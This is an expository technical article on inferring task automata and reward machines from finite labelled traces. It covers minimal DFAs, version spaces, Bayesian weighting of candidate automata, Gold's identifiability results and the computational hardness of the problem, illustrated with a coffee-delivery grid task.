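# Inferring Task Automata from Finite Traces: Identifiability and Computational Hardness

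## Task automata, traces and what it means to fit them

A task automaton is a small finite-state machine that specifies what an agent should achieve in a task that unfolds over time. When the task is to fetch a coffee and bring it to an office, for example, the order of events matters, and the agent's final location is not enough to tell whether it has succeeded. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, sometimes write such automata by hand. Often, however, they have only a record of what happened on various attempts and which attempts earned a reward, and they must infer the automaton from that record.

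Computer scientists have studied this inference problem, known as grammatical inference, since at least the 1970s. Any finite record fits many automata, which agree on the recorded attempts but differ on others. Researchers commonly look for the smallest automaton that fits. This search is NP-hard (no known method is fast on every input), and several automata may tie for smallest.

### Why some rewards need memory

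In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use an example in which an agent moves one square at a time through an office laid out as a grid. Some squares hold a coffee machine, one is the office, and others hold decorations that break if the agent steps on them. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) describe a successful run in such a grid. The agent starts one square to the right of a coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and moves down twice into the office, where it receives a reward of 1. Without the first two moves, the agent would have reached the same office square by the same last step but received no reward.

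Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that rewards are Markovian, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up. The coffee reward is not Markovian, because the two runs end with the same step into the office but receive different rewards. The usual remedy is to give the agent a small memory and let the reward depend on both the memory and the position. In a task automaton, that memory is the automaton's current state.

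The automaton reads events, which a detector (called a labelling function in the literature) extracts from the raw steps. The coffee task needs only two events: c, when the agent reaches the coffee machine, and o, when it enters the office. A trace is the finite sequence of events from one attempt. If we ignore uneventful steps, the successful run above has the trace co. The empty trace, ε, has no events. A trace's label is positive if the attempt earned the reward and negative if it did not. A sample is a finite set of labelled traces. Parac and colleagues use "label" differently, for the set of events at a single step.

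### Automata that accept and automata that pay

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, accepts or rejects each trace. Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, pictured it as a black box with a keyboard. Someone types in a sequence of symbols and presses a button to mark the end, and a light comes on for "yes" or "no". A DFA consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of events Σ, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ, which gives the next state δ(q, e) for every state q and event e. The automaton begins in q₀ and applies δ once for each event in the trace. It accepts the trace if it ends in a state in F. Its language is the set of traces it accepts, and a language is regular if some DFA accepts it.

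Suppose the true task pays when an o comes at some point after a c. Three states are enough for it:

| State | Next state after c | Next state after o | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | holding | start | no |
| holding | holding | done | no |
| done | done | done | yes |

This DFA accepts co, and also oco and ccoo. It rejects ooc, where the office visits came too early.

A reward machine tracks a task in the same way and also outputs rewards along the way. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of terminal states (which may be empty, for tasks that never end), a state-transition function and a reward function. The transition function takes the current state and the set of events true at that step, since more than one can happen at once. In a *simple* reward machine, the reward function takes the same two inputs and returns a number.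 Their machine for the coffee task moves from its first state to its second when the agent gets coffee, and from there to a terminal state, with a reward of 1, when the agent reaches the office. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

The two kinds of automaton are closely related. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) identifies a class of reward machines that amount to DFAs. These machines give a reward of 1 on any step that enters a final state from outside it and 0 otherwise, and they can never leave a final state and come back to it.

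Once the agent tracks the pair (position in the grid, state of the machine), the reward is Markovian again and ordinary learning algorithms apply. But a reward machine can distinguish histories only by regular languages, so it cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as the number of times the agent has visited a square.

The machine also speeds up learning. An agent that reaches the office by chance without coffee has still learned a way to the office, and an algorithm that knows the task has a second stage can use that experience for it. Xu and colleagues consider it unrealistic in many practical settings to assume that someone supplies the machine, so their learner infers a reward machine while learning to act. In a simulated driving task, it reached optimal behaviour within 100,000 training steps, while two baselines still received almost no reward after as many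 as two million.

### Histories that share a state

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, gives the exact number of states a task needs. Malkin (2024), in *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications*, builds it on distinguishing extensions. A continuation z distinguishes two histories x and y if exactly one of xz and yz belongs to the language. If no z distinguishes them, the two histories are equivalent for the task.

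If two histories lead a DFA to the same state, they still lead to the same state after any shared continuation. Distinguishable histories therefore need different states, so a DFA must have at least as many states as there are classes of equivalent histories. That many are enough, because one can build a DFA with one state per class that starts in the class of ε and moves on event e from the class of x to the class of xe. So a language is regular exactly when the number of classes is finite, and Rabin and Scott, who credit Nerode, state the corollary that this number is the least number of states of any automaton for the language. The smallest DFA is also unique "up to naming", as Har-Peled (2020) puts it in *Algorithms & Models of Computation*, meaning that any two smallest DFAs for a language differ only in the names of their states.

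The coffee task has three equivalence classes, represented by ε, c and co. The continuation o distinguishes ε from c, because o earns nothing and co earns the reward. The empty continuation distinguishes co from both, because co has already earned the reward. Every other trace belongs to one of these classes. For example, oo is equivalent to ε, because an agent that has visited the office twice without coffee has the same task left as one that has not yet moved.

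A task that is short to describe can have many classes. One of Malkin's examples, adapted to the office, is a task that gives reward if the n-th event from the end was a coffee. Its minimal DFA has 2ⁿ states (1,024 for n = 10), because it must track which of the last n events were coffees. A task that gives reward when the numbers of coffees and office visits are equal has infinitely many classes, so no finite automaton can represent it.

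### Fitting a sample

The theorem assumes a language that classifies every possible trace, but an inference algorithm has only a sample of traces labeled positive or negative. An automaton is consistent with the sample if it accepts every positive trace and rejects every negative one. In *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, Heule and Verwer describe the usual goal as finding "a (non-unique) smallest DFA" that is consistent.

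Two attempts are enough to produce a sample in which co is positive and ε, c and o are negative, if the reward is recorded after each event. One agent fetches coffee and delivers it, and another walks straight into the office.

No two-state automaton fits this sample. The start state must reject because ε is negative, so the other state must accept, or the automaton would reject co. Since c is negative, c must lead from the start state back to itself. But then co and o end in the same state, although co is positive and o is negative.

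With three states there is a solution, and part of it is forced. Call the states reached by ε, c and co *start*, *holding* and *done*, as before. They must all be different, for the reasons given in the last section, and only *done* accepts. The sample thus fixes two of the six transitions, from *start* to *holding* on c and from *holding* to *done* on o. Four remain open:

- An office visit before any coffee can lead back to *start* or on to *holding*. It cannot lead to *done*, because o is negative. That makes 2 choices.
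- A second coffee can lead to any of the three states, because no trace in the sample contains two coffees. That makes 3 choices.
- After the reward, c and o can each lead anywhere. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 choices.

So 2 × 3 × 9 = 54 three-state DFAs are consistent with the sample. Each is minimal, because its three states are reachable and distinguishable. No two are the same up to renaming of states, because the traces ε, c and co determine which state is which. Since the minimal DFA of a language is unique up to renaming, the 54 DFAs recognize 54 different languages.

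Many of these differences concern what happens after the agent has been successful. If the episode ends at the reward they disappear, and six objectives remain. (The class of machines that Xu and colleagues single out gives the same six, because *done* would have to lead to itself on both events.) A few further traces show how they differ:

| Office visit before coffee | Second coffee | Does oo pay? | Does cc pay? | Does cco pay? |
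|---|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | does nothing (the true task) | no | no | yes |
| does nothing | cancels the first | no | no | no |
| does nothing | earns the reward | no | yes | already over |
| counts as coffee | does nothing | yes | no | yes |
| counts as coffee | cancels the first | yes | no | no |
| counts as coffee | earns the reward | yes | yes | already over |

The first row is obviously the intended one to a person, because they know what coffee is for. Nothing in the four labelled traces supports that row over the other five.

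### The minimal DFA of a language and the smallest DFA for a sample

Both notions minimize the number of states, but the minimal DFA of a language is unique, while a sample usually has several smallest consistent DFAs. These can also be smaller than the DFA of the true task. Without the trace o, the sample above can be fitted by a two-state automaton in which c has no effect and any visit to the office is rewarded. An agent that follows this automaton never fetches coffee.

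The difference arises because a sample lacks some labels. With a complete language, "no continuation distinguishes x from y" is an equivalence relation, so it divides histories into separate classes. With a sample, it may not be one. This sample contains no continuation that distinguishes o from ε, and none that distinguishes o from c, since it has no label for oo. So o could share a state with either ε or c, but ε and c cannot share a state with each other because the sample does distinguish them. Whoever builds the automaton has to choose one of the two for o, which gives the factor of 2 in the count.

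A larger sample does not necessarily leave only one smallest consistent DFA. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, generated 100 random samples per setting from DFAs with 5 to 12 states and two symbols, and looked for all the smallest DFAs consistent with each sample. With five strings per state, 77 to 100 of the samples in each setting had more than one. The range was 25 to 52 with ten strings per state and 5 to 20 with twenty-five.

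These figures understate the ambiguity, because the count skips automata that differ only in transitions the sample never uses. Ulyantsev and colleagues force every unused transition to lead back to the state it starts from. On the coffee sample, this rule reduces the 54 DFAs to two, which disagree only about the early office visit. The rule amounts to assuming that an event never seen in a given situation has no effect there. This is right for a second coffee, but the assumption comes from the programmer rather than the sample.

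### Determined, computable, important

Questions about inferred task automata come in three kinds, and an answer to one settles little about the others.

The coffee sample does not determine which automaton is correct. More computing power would not help, because even listing all 54 automata instantly would give no better grounds for choosing among them.

Finding a DFA consistent with the traces is a search problem. There are 3⁶ × 2³ = 5,832 ways to fill in the table of a three-state DFA over two events, few enough to check one by one, but about 10²³ for ten states. There are better methods than checking every table, but Xu and colleagues point out that deciding whether a consistent machine with at most k states exists is NP-complete.

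An inferred reward machine can contain an error that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) includes a test case set in an office where one coffee machine makes weak coffee, worth 1 on delivery, and another makes strong coffee, worth 2. In the inferred reward machine, stepping on a decoration while carrying strong coffee wrongly leads to the state for weak coffee. The optimal policy is still to pick up the strong coffee and avoid the decorations.

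A machine can also be correct but of little use. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a building in which an agent sees only the room it is in and earns a reward for each cookie it finds. The smallest machine that reproduces this reward is correct, but it doesn't track where a cookie might be, which the agent needs to know.

Among the six coffee objectives, the one in which a second coffee cancels the first is harmless if the route from the coffee machine to the office does not pass a coffee machine again, because an agent already holding coffee has no reason to go back for more. An objective in which an early office visit counts as coffee is harmful if the office is close and the coffee machine is far away, because the quickest way to the reward is then to enter the office, step out and enter again without fetching coffee.

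## The set of automata that fit a sample, and probabilities over it

The four labelled traces in the coffee sample fit 54 three-state automata, or six objectives if the episode ends at the reward. The version space is the set of all automata of a given kind that fit the sample. A learner can keep this whole set instead of picking one member. It can then give each member a probability and plan with several in mind, or look for a new trace that would rule out many of them.

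### Between the prefix tree and a single state

Without a limit on the number of states, the version space is infinite, because an automaton with enough states can fit the sample and do anything at all on longer traces. *What is the search space of Regular Inference?* (Dupont, Miclet and Vidal, 1994) orders part of this space by treating inference as a search through a lattice. The search starts from the prefix tree, which has one state for each prefix of a recorded trace and does not generalise. Merging states gives a smaller machine that treats the merged histories alike. Each way of merging is a partition of the tree's states into groups, and each group becomes one state of the new machine. One partition lies above another if further merging turns the second into the first. The prefix tree is at the bottom of the lattice, and a single-state machine that accepts every trace or rejects every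 trace is at the top.

The coffee sample's tree has four states, reached by ε, c, o and co, and only co accepts. These states have 15 partitions. Ten of them group co with a rejecting state and so contradict the sample. Of the other five, two group ε with c, which the sample distinguishes. The remaining three fit the sample: the tree itself, the partition that merges o with ε (an early office visit does nothing) and the one that merges o with c (an early office visit counts as coffee).

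Dupont and Miclet (1998), in *Inférence grammaticale régulière*, work out the theory for trees built from the positive traces alone. Merging states of such a tree can add traces to the language but never remove one, so only the negative traces limit the merging. The machines whose states cannot be merged further without accepting a negative trace form what they call the border set, which can contain machines for several different languages.

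Merging creates only transitions that some recorded trace uses. The two three-state machines above therefore have no transition for a second coffee, and each can be completed to give 27 of the 54 complete DFAs. Dupont and Miclet prove that the minimal automaton of the true language is in the lattice if the positive traces together use all of that automaton's transitions and accepting states. For the coffee task, the single trace occoco is enough. Its tree has seven states, which can be partitioned in 877 ways, and one of these partitions gives the true automaton.

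The number of partitions grows very fast. Write S(N, i) for the number of ways to divide N states into i groups. The last state either joins one of the i groups that the others already form or starts a group of its own, so

S(N, i) = i · S(N−1, i) + S(N−1, i−1).

Summing over i gives 15 partitions for 4 states, 115,975 for 10 and about 8.5 × 10²³ for 30. A handful of traces with six or seven events each can easily have 30 distinct prefixes.

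### How many languages there are

Different partitions can yield machines for the same language, so counting the languages themselves is also useful. Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit counted them for up to six states and two events in *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*, and *Counting distinct n-state DFAs* (2024) lists the count for seven states.

| States, at most | Distinct languages over two events |
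|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 26 |
| 3 | 1,054 |
| 4 | 57,068 |
| 5 | 3,762,374 |
| 6 | 290,480,170 |
| 7 | 25,784,367,022 |

The 5,832 ways to fill in a three-state table thus describe only 1,054 languages, since many tables differ only in the names of their states or contain states that are unreachable or redundant. The number of languages still grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, n. Domaratzki and colleagues show why with a construction that fixes the transitions for one event so that this event alone is enough to distinguish all n states. The other event can then lead from each state to any state, which gives nⁿ different languages.

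There are 16 ways to label the four coffee traces, so a labelling fits about 66 of the 1,054 languages on average. The recorded labelling fits 54, which is fairly typical. Raising the limit from three states to six increases the average to 18 million.

Each additional label can at best halve the set, so singling out one language takes at least 11 labels when the automata are limited to three states and at least 35 when they are limited to seven. Few traces split the set that evenly.

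### Weighing the candidates

Bayesian inference attaches a probability to each candidate. It starts from a prior P(A), the probability of automaton A before any data. The likelihood P(D | A) is the probability of the data D if A is the true task. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

P(A | D) = P(A) P(D | A) / Σ P(B) P(D | B),

where the sum runs over all candidates B. The result is the posterior. If the labels are always right and the choice of traces does not depend on the task, the likelihood is the same for every consistent automaton and zero for the rest. The posterior is then just the prior, restricted to the version space and rescaled.

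If each of the six coffee objectives has probability 1/6, the probability that oo is rewarded is 1/2, because three of the objectives reward it. The probability is 1/3 for cc and 1 for co. If an agent then enters the office twice and gets no reward, three objectives remain, each with probability 1/3. If one label in ten is wrong, the same observation no longer rules out the other three objectives. Their probabilities fall to 1/30 each, while those of the three that withhold reward for oo rise to 0.3 each.

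A uniform prior over languages depends on the maximum number of states allowed. Nearly 99% of languages with at most six states need all six, so a uniform prior over them strongly favours complicated tasks. This is one reason to use priors that favour small automata.

When the traces come from a demonstrator who is trying to succeed, the likelihood should account for the choice of traces, which is evidence too. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, infer tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their formulas combine three sorts of rule: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually be complete, or one subtask must come before another. In place of a model of the demonstrator, they assume that each additional rule doubles the likelihood of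 a demonstration that satisfies the whole formula. A demonstration is less likely to satisfy a strict formula by accident, so one that does is better evidence for that formula. There are too many formulas to list, so the program draws 10,000 samples from the posterior by a random walk.

The method was tested on 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table, given by six people using eight pieces of tableware. The only ordering rule in the true task was that the large plate goes down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. With a prior that arranges the pieces in separate chains, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With a prior that favours longer chains, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to go down before the spoon, which the demonstrators had done in 67 of the 71, presumably from habit. A robot that obeys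 this extra rule still sets the table correctly, but it rejects some correct orders.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, model the demonstrator. They adapt a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The method assumes that the demonstrator acts as randomly as its level of performance allows. This accounts for the environment, since reaching the office is weak evidence about the task if every corridor leads there. The direct calculation takes time exponential in the length of an episode, and they make it polynomial by storing the possible futures in a compressed diagram.

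A cruder approach is to classify new traces by majority vote among many consistent automata. Kontos (2025), in *Ensemble Techniques for DFA Learning*, did this with 100 DFAs per dataset, each built by merging states of the prefix tree at random. On datasets with sparse samples, the vote predicted labels better than a single DFA built with a leading merging heuristic. This shows that the automata a learner would normally discard carry useful information, though the vote is not a posterior, since random merging reaches some automata far more often than others.

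### Acting when several machines remain

Suppose the reward for the coffee task is 1. The coffee machine is far away, so fetching and delivering coffee carries an effort penalty of 0.5, while entering the office twice carries a penalty of only 0.1. Suppose also that the posterior splits 70% evenly among the three objectives in which an early office visit counts as coffee, and the other 30% evenly among the rest.

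| The agent plans for | Value of oo | Value of co | It chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| the most probable machine | 0.9 | 0.5 | oo |
| the expectation over all six | 0.6 | 0.5 | oo |
| the worst case among the six | −0.1 | 0.5 | co |

Under the uniform posterior, oo has an expected value of only 0.4, so the expectation also favours co. The preference switches to oo at 60%. If the true task does require coffee, an agent that chooses oo gets no reward. It will discover this on the first attempt if it still receives real rewards, but it may never discover it if it trains on an inferred machine, because that machine rewards oo.

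Planning for the worst case looks best here because one behaviour succeeds under every candidate automaton. It fails if labels can be wrong, because then no automaton's probability ever reaches zero, so whatever the agent does, some candidate gives it no reward.

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) compares four ways to act on a probability distribution over formulas. The agent can satisfy the most probable formula, or as many formulas as possible regardless of their probability. It can maximise the probability-weighted sum of satisfied formulas, which the paper calls minimum regret, although it is an expectation. Or it can drop the least probable formulas, up to a total probability δ, and maximise the weighted sum over the rest. None of these strictly optimises for the worst case. For any of the four, the formulas compile into one automaton that tracks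 them all and gives a reward at the end, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the agent on it.

Their robot experiment used the dinner-table posterior after 30 demonstrations, the most uncertain one available. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most probable. For each criterion they ran a robot arm 20 times and a simulation 20,000 times.

| Criterion | Formulas used | States in the automaton | Robot runs with a violation | Simulated runs with a violation | Different placement orders in simulation |
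|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Drop up to 10% | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Drop up to 30% | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most probable only | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, so a robot that followed it broke that rule about half the time. Adding the next two formulas almost eliminated these violations, even though the true formula was not among the three. But using more formulas also made the robot more cautious, and with all 25 it found fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders for placing the eight pieces.

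This works because the formulas were largely compatible, so the robot could satisfy the strict and loose ones together. When formulas conflict, the criteria can lead to different behaviour. In a small example from the same paper, two formulas with probabilities of 5% and 15% forbid visiting a location, and a third, with 80%, requires it. An agent that satisfies as many formulas as possible avoids the location, while one that maximises the expectation visits it.

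### Choosing the next trace

The remaining option is to collect more data, and some traces are much more informative than others. Another co would teach the coffee agent nothing, because all six objectives reward it. Trying oo would rule out three of the six, whatever the result. One run of cco would then identify the objective, because the reward is recorded after each event and so the run also gives a label for cc.

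*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) applies the same idea to a learner that sees neither events nor rewards. The learner sees only the grid squares an expert passes through and the probability of each of the expert's actions after each history. If the expert acts differently on the same square after two histories, the reward machine must be in different states after them. A SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, then finds all the machines that meet these constraints, along with the events they assign to the squares.

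One task was to patrol four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 squares. Histories of up to six steps left 1,152 solutions. Histories of up to nine steps left 36, which were all the true machine under different names. Its three non-initial states can be named in six ways, and so can three of its four events. If each of the 1,152 also comes with 36 renamings, they amount to 32 different machines. The paper proves that histories longer than the number of grid squares times the square of the maximum number of states rule out nothing further. With a limit of four states, that bound is 256 steps, far more than the nine that were enough here.

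At nine steps, full enumeration produced 414 million pairs of histories that must lead to different states, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore stop the full enumeration at six steps and choose longer histories selectively. They sample the remaining machines and search for pairs of histories that lead to the same state in about half of the sample and to different states in the other half. Then they check what the expert does after each history. If the expert's behaviour differs, this eliminates every machine that puts the two histories in the same state. If it does not differ, no machine is eliminated, because an expert can act the same way in two different states, whereas a labelled coffee trace eliminates candidates whichever label it gets.

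With 200 sampled machines and up to 250 pairs checked per added step, the selective method reached the 36 correct solutions by a depth of 13 in 29 of 30 trials. Random queries left 378 candidates on average at that depth. The selective method needed about 0.15 gigabytes for its pairs and half the total computing time. The gap was wider on a second task, in which a robot carries goods back and forth between two places while avoiding a danger zone. Over 150,000 machines fitted histories of three steps. Starting from 10,000 of these, the selective method with 100 sampled machines found the true one in all 15 trials by a depth of 12, while random queries had found no useful constraint by a depth of 20.

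## Why successful examples alone do not identify a task

The coffee sample includes three traces that earned no reward: ε, c and o. Many real records have no such traces. People who demonstrate a task usually do it properly, and it is undesirable to make a hospital robot fail on purpose to provide data. Parac and colleagues point out that an agent with a working reward machine can have the same problem, because it may keep taking one good path to the goal and record little else. The main early result on learning from successes alone was negative.

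### Gold's model

In 1967 E. Mark Gold described language learning as an endless process. A teacher picks a language from a class that the learner knows and shows its strings one at a time. The strings may come in any order and repeat, but each must eventually appear. Such a sequence is called a presentation of the language. After each string, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the language in the limit if, on every presentation, its guess is correct from some point on and never changes again. It identifies a class if it identifies every language in the class. For tasks, the strings are rewarded traces and the language is the set of all traces that the task rewards.

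The definition concerns classes of languages because a program that always prints the right answer trivially identifies any single language. Shafer (2021) explains in *Language Identification in the Limit* that Gold was thinking partly of children, who mostly hear correct sentences and are rarely told which ones are wrong.

Some infinite classes of languages can be identified from successful examples alone. For example, if the language is known to be finite, the learner can always guess exactly the set of strings it has seen so far. Once every string in the language has appeared, the guess is correct and stays correct.

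### The teacher's winning strategy

Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. One such class consists of all finite sets of traces plus the coffee task, which rewards infinitely many traces. We can list the traces it rewards in some order, say co, cco, oco and so on. The teacher uses the following strategy against any given learner.

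1. Show co again and again until the learner guesses {co}. An endless run of co is a presentation of {co}, so a successful learner must make this guess eventually.
2. Show cco again and again until the learner guesses {co, cco}, which it must do for the same reason.
3. Carry on with oco and every later trace on the list.

If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the teacher stays at that step forever, and the learner fails on a finite language. Otherwise, every trace on the list appears, so the whole sequence is a presentation of the coffee task. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails on the coffee task.

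Because every finite language is regular, no learner can identify the class of all regular languages from positive examples, even with unlimited computing power.

Excluding finite languages does not solve the problem either. Suppose each task in a class rewards every trace except one. A learner can identify these tasks by guessing that the forbidden trace is the first one, in some fixed order, that it has not yet seen. But if the class also includes the task that rewards every trace, no learner can identify the enlarged class, because at every point infinitely many traces are still unseen and any of them might be forbidden.

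### What negative traces add

Suppose instead that the teacher eventually shows every possible trace, rewarded or not, with its label. Then a simple method identifies every regular language. The learner lists all DFAs by size, which is possible because there are finitely many of each size, and after each example guesses the earliest one that fits everything so far. The true task has a DFA on the list. Any earlier DFA with a different language mislabels some trace, and the learner discards it for good when that trace appears. Only finitely many DFAs come earlier, so the learner eventually settles on the first DFA for the right language.

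A learner cannot tell from finitely many examples that it has found the right automaton, because the same examples could also fit a wrong one whose first error is on a longer trace. This changes if the number of states is limited. Bordais and Neider (2025) recall in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* that two DFAs with at most n states and different languages must disagree on some trace of length at most 2n − 2. With at most three states and two event types, the labels of all 31 traces of up to four events would therefore be enough to identify the task.

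### The machine that always pays

With rewarded traces alone, the same method fails because the first DFA that fits is the one-state machine that accepts every trace. No rewarded trace can rule this machine out, and the usual preference for small automata selects it because no DFA is smaller. An agent trained on it can earn its reward by standing still.

Of the 1,054 languages with at most three states, exactly half (527) reward co, because complementing a language reverses its label for co without changing the number of states it needs. The labels of ε, c and o reduce these 527 candidates to 54. More rewarded traces would also reduce the number, but the machine that rewards every trace would remain consistent with all of them.

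If the reward is recorded after each event, a successful run also provides some negative labels. In the run co, the prefixes ε and c earn no reward, which rules out the one-state machine. But the two-state machine that rewards any visit to the office still fits, and Gold's argument still applies. When episodes end at the reward, every rewarded trace has the same pattern of labels, with no reward until the last event, so the pattern does not help the learner tell one such task from another.

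### Tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes of languages a learner can identify from positive examples. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set T of its strings such that no language in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen every string in T, it can guess L without the risk that the true language is a proper subset of L.

Suppose there are only two candidate tasks, one that rewards any trace with an office visit and one that requires coffee first. The set {o} is a tell-tale for the office task, so the learner should guess the coffee task until it sees o rewarded, then switch to the office task. If the office task is correct but the demonstrator fetches coffee anyway, the guess stays wrong until the demonstrator skips the coffee. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a similar pair to show that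 no number of examples fixed in advance guarantees a correct guess, even with two candidates.

Angluin proved that a class is identifiable exactly when every language in it has a tell-tale and a program can list the tell-tale's strings for each language. Shafer sets out an argument for why tell-tales are necessary. If a learner identifies L, some finite sequence of strings from L must fix its guess, so that no further strings from L change it. Otherwise the teacher could keep inserting strings that do. The strings in that sequence form a tell-tale. If a smaller language L′ in the class contained them all, the teacher could begin a presentation of L′ with the same sequence, and the learner would stay at L.

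In Gold's class the coffee task has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its traces is itself a language in the class. In a finite class, every language L has a tell-tale, which can be built by taking, for each proper subset of L in the class, one string that is in L but not in the subset. Limiting the number of states makes the class finite, so identification from successes becomes possible. With three states, the seven traces of at most two events are a tell-tale for the machine that accepts every trace. Any three-state DFA that accepts all seven also accepts every trace, because each state it can reach is reachable within two events and so must be accepting.

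### Rewarding as few traces as possible

Bordais and Neider study a selection rule that suits this situation. The candidates are the DFAs with at most n states, for a given n, that accept every rewarded trace. The rule picks a candidate that accepts the fewest traces of length up to 2n − 2. If one candidate's language is a proper subset of another's, it accepts fewer traces within that length, because the two languages must differ on some trace that short. So no candidate's language is a proper subset of the chosen DFA's language.

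The rule also identifies in the limit every task with at most n states. If a candidate has a different language and a count no higher than the true task's, it must reject some trace that the task rewards, and that trace eventually appears.

Guesses from few traces can still be odd. With three states and only the trace co, the selected automaton accepts exactly the repetitions of co, including zero repetitions (ε, co, coco and so on), so it rewards an agent that does nothing. With the traces co, cco, oco and ooco, the selected automaton accepts six traces of up to four events. It behaves exactly like the true task until the first reward, and the next event returns it to the start. It is therefore equivalent to the coffee task if the episode ends at the first reward.

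The limit on states now rules out candidate automata, as negative traces did before. With four states and co as the only example, the selected automaton rewards only co, so an agent that picks up a second coffee on the way earns nothing.

Bordais and Neider prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some DFA with at most n states accepts all the examples and at most k traces of length up to 2n − 2. A proposed DFA is easy to check by counting the traces that reach each state, one length at a time. The hardness proof encodes a logical satisfiability problem as a set of positive examples. The cap k takes the place of negative examples, because a DFA that sends the wrong histories to the same state accepts more than k traces within the length limit.

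Since the problem is in NP, a program can find the smallest k by binary search, with one SAT solver call per step. For eight states and three events there are about 7.2 million traces to count, so 23 steps are enough. The best earlier algorithm starts from the DFA that accepts every trace and uses the solver to find smaller and smaller languages. The only known bound on its number of steps is exponential in n. But on 28 samples of about 1,000 words each, it never took more than about 20 steps, and it easily beat a version of the counting method that used integer programming. Counting was more useful as a warm start. For the ten cases on which the older algorithm needed at least 500 seconds, Bordais and Neider first ran a quick heuristic search for a DFA with a low count. Starting from that DFA made the whole computation much faster in three of them.

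### Restricting the shape of the task

Another option is to keep infinitely many candidates but restrict their structure. A language is zero-reversible if it has a DFA with one accepting state in which no event leads from two different states into the same state. Such a DFA is also deterministic when run backwards. Learners can identify this class from positive examples, and *On inferring zero-reversible languages* (Makinen, 2000) gives a linear-time method.

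The method returns the smallest zero-reversible language that contains the examples. Given co and cco, it must merge the two accepting states of the prefix tree. The states reached by c and cc then both lead to the accepting state on o, so they must merge too. Now both the start state and this merged state lead to the merged state on c, so those two must also merge. The resulting machine accepts o, which makes the coffee optional even though both examples include it.

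Angluin's k-reversible languages relax the condition: two states may lead to the same state on the same event if no sequence of k events can lead to both. If episodes end at the reward, the coffee task is 1-reversible, and a 1-reversible learner can identify it exactly from the four traces co, cco, oco and ooco. If the agent can carry on after the reward, the task is not k-reversible for any k, because k coffees in a row can occur both before and after a delivery. The learner would still return a machine consistent with the positive examples, and nothing in those examples would show that the task lies outside the learner's class.

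The restriction does suit some real sequences. *Reversible Automata and Induction of the English Auxiliary System* describes a program that learned the order of English auxiliary verbs (as in "could have been") as a 1-reversible automaton from half of the possible sequences.

### Assumptions about the examples

In Gold's model, a million demonstrations that all include coffee are no better evidence that the task requires coffee than one such demonstration. People, however, treat such a pattern as evidence, and a probabilistic model of the demonstrator justifies this. If a demonstrator of the office task would fetch coffee half the time, ten demonstrations that all include coffee are 1,024 times as likely under the coffee task as under the office task. The drawback is that habits can be mistaken for rules, as happened with the fork and the spoon in the table-setting experiment.

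With a strong enough model of the demonstrator, very little data can be enough to identify a task. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) assumes the same kind of partly random demonstrator as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia. Its algorithm alternates between proposing labelled traces that would make the demonstrations more likely and sampling automata that fit those labels. It identifies a task DFA from one or two expert demonstrations.

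*LATMOS* (Zhan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) generates the missing negative examples by cutting a demonstration at some point, filling in the rest with random observations and labelling the random part as a failure. This assumes that nearly all random sequences fail, which is reasonable for camera images but wrong for the coffee events. Of the 32 sequences of five events, 26 have an o somewhere after a c and so would succeed.

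Extra information in each example also helps. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) colour every prefix of each example, a little like adding comments to computer code. They prove that for any countable list of languages over k symbols, suitable colourings with k + 1 colours make identification possible. Two colours are enough if the languages are regular and infinite. The learner has to know in advance how each candidate language would colour its strings, so someone must design the colourings with all the possible tasks in mind.

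### Producing new successes without knowing the task

Kleinberg and Mullainathan weaken the goal instead, so that the learner does not have to identify the language. After each example, the learner outputs one string. It generates in the limit if, from some point on, every output is a string of the true language that the teacher has not yet shown. They prove that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, including the list of all infinite regular languages.

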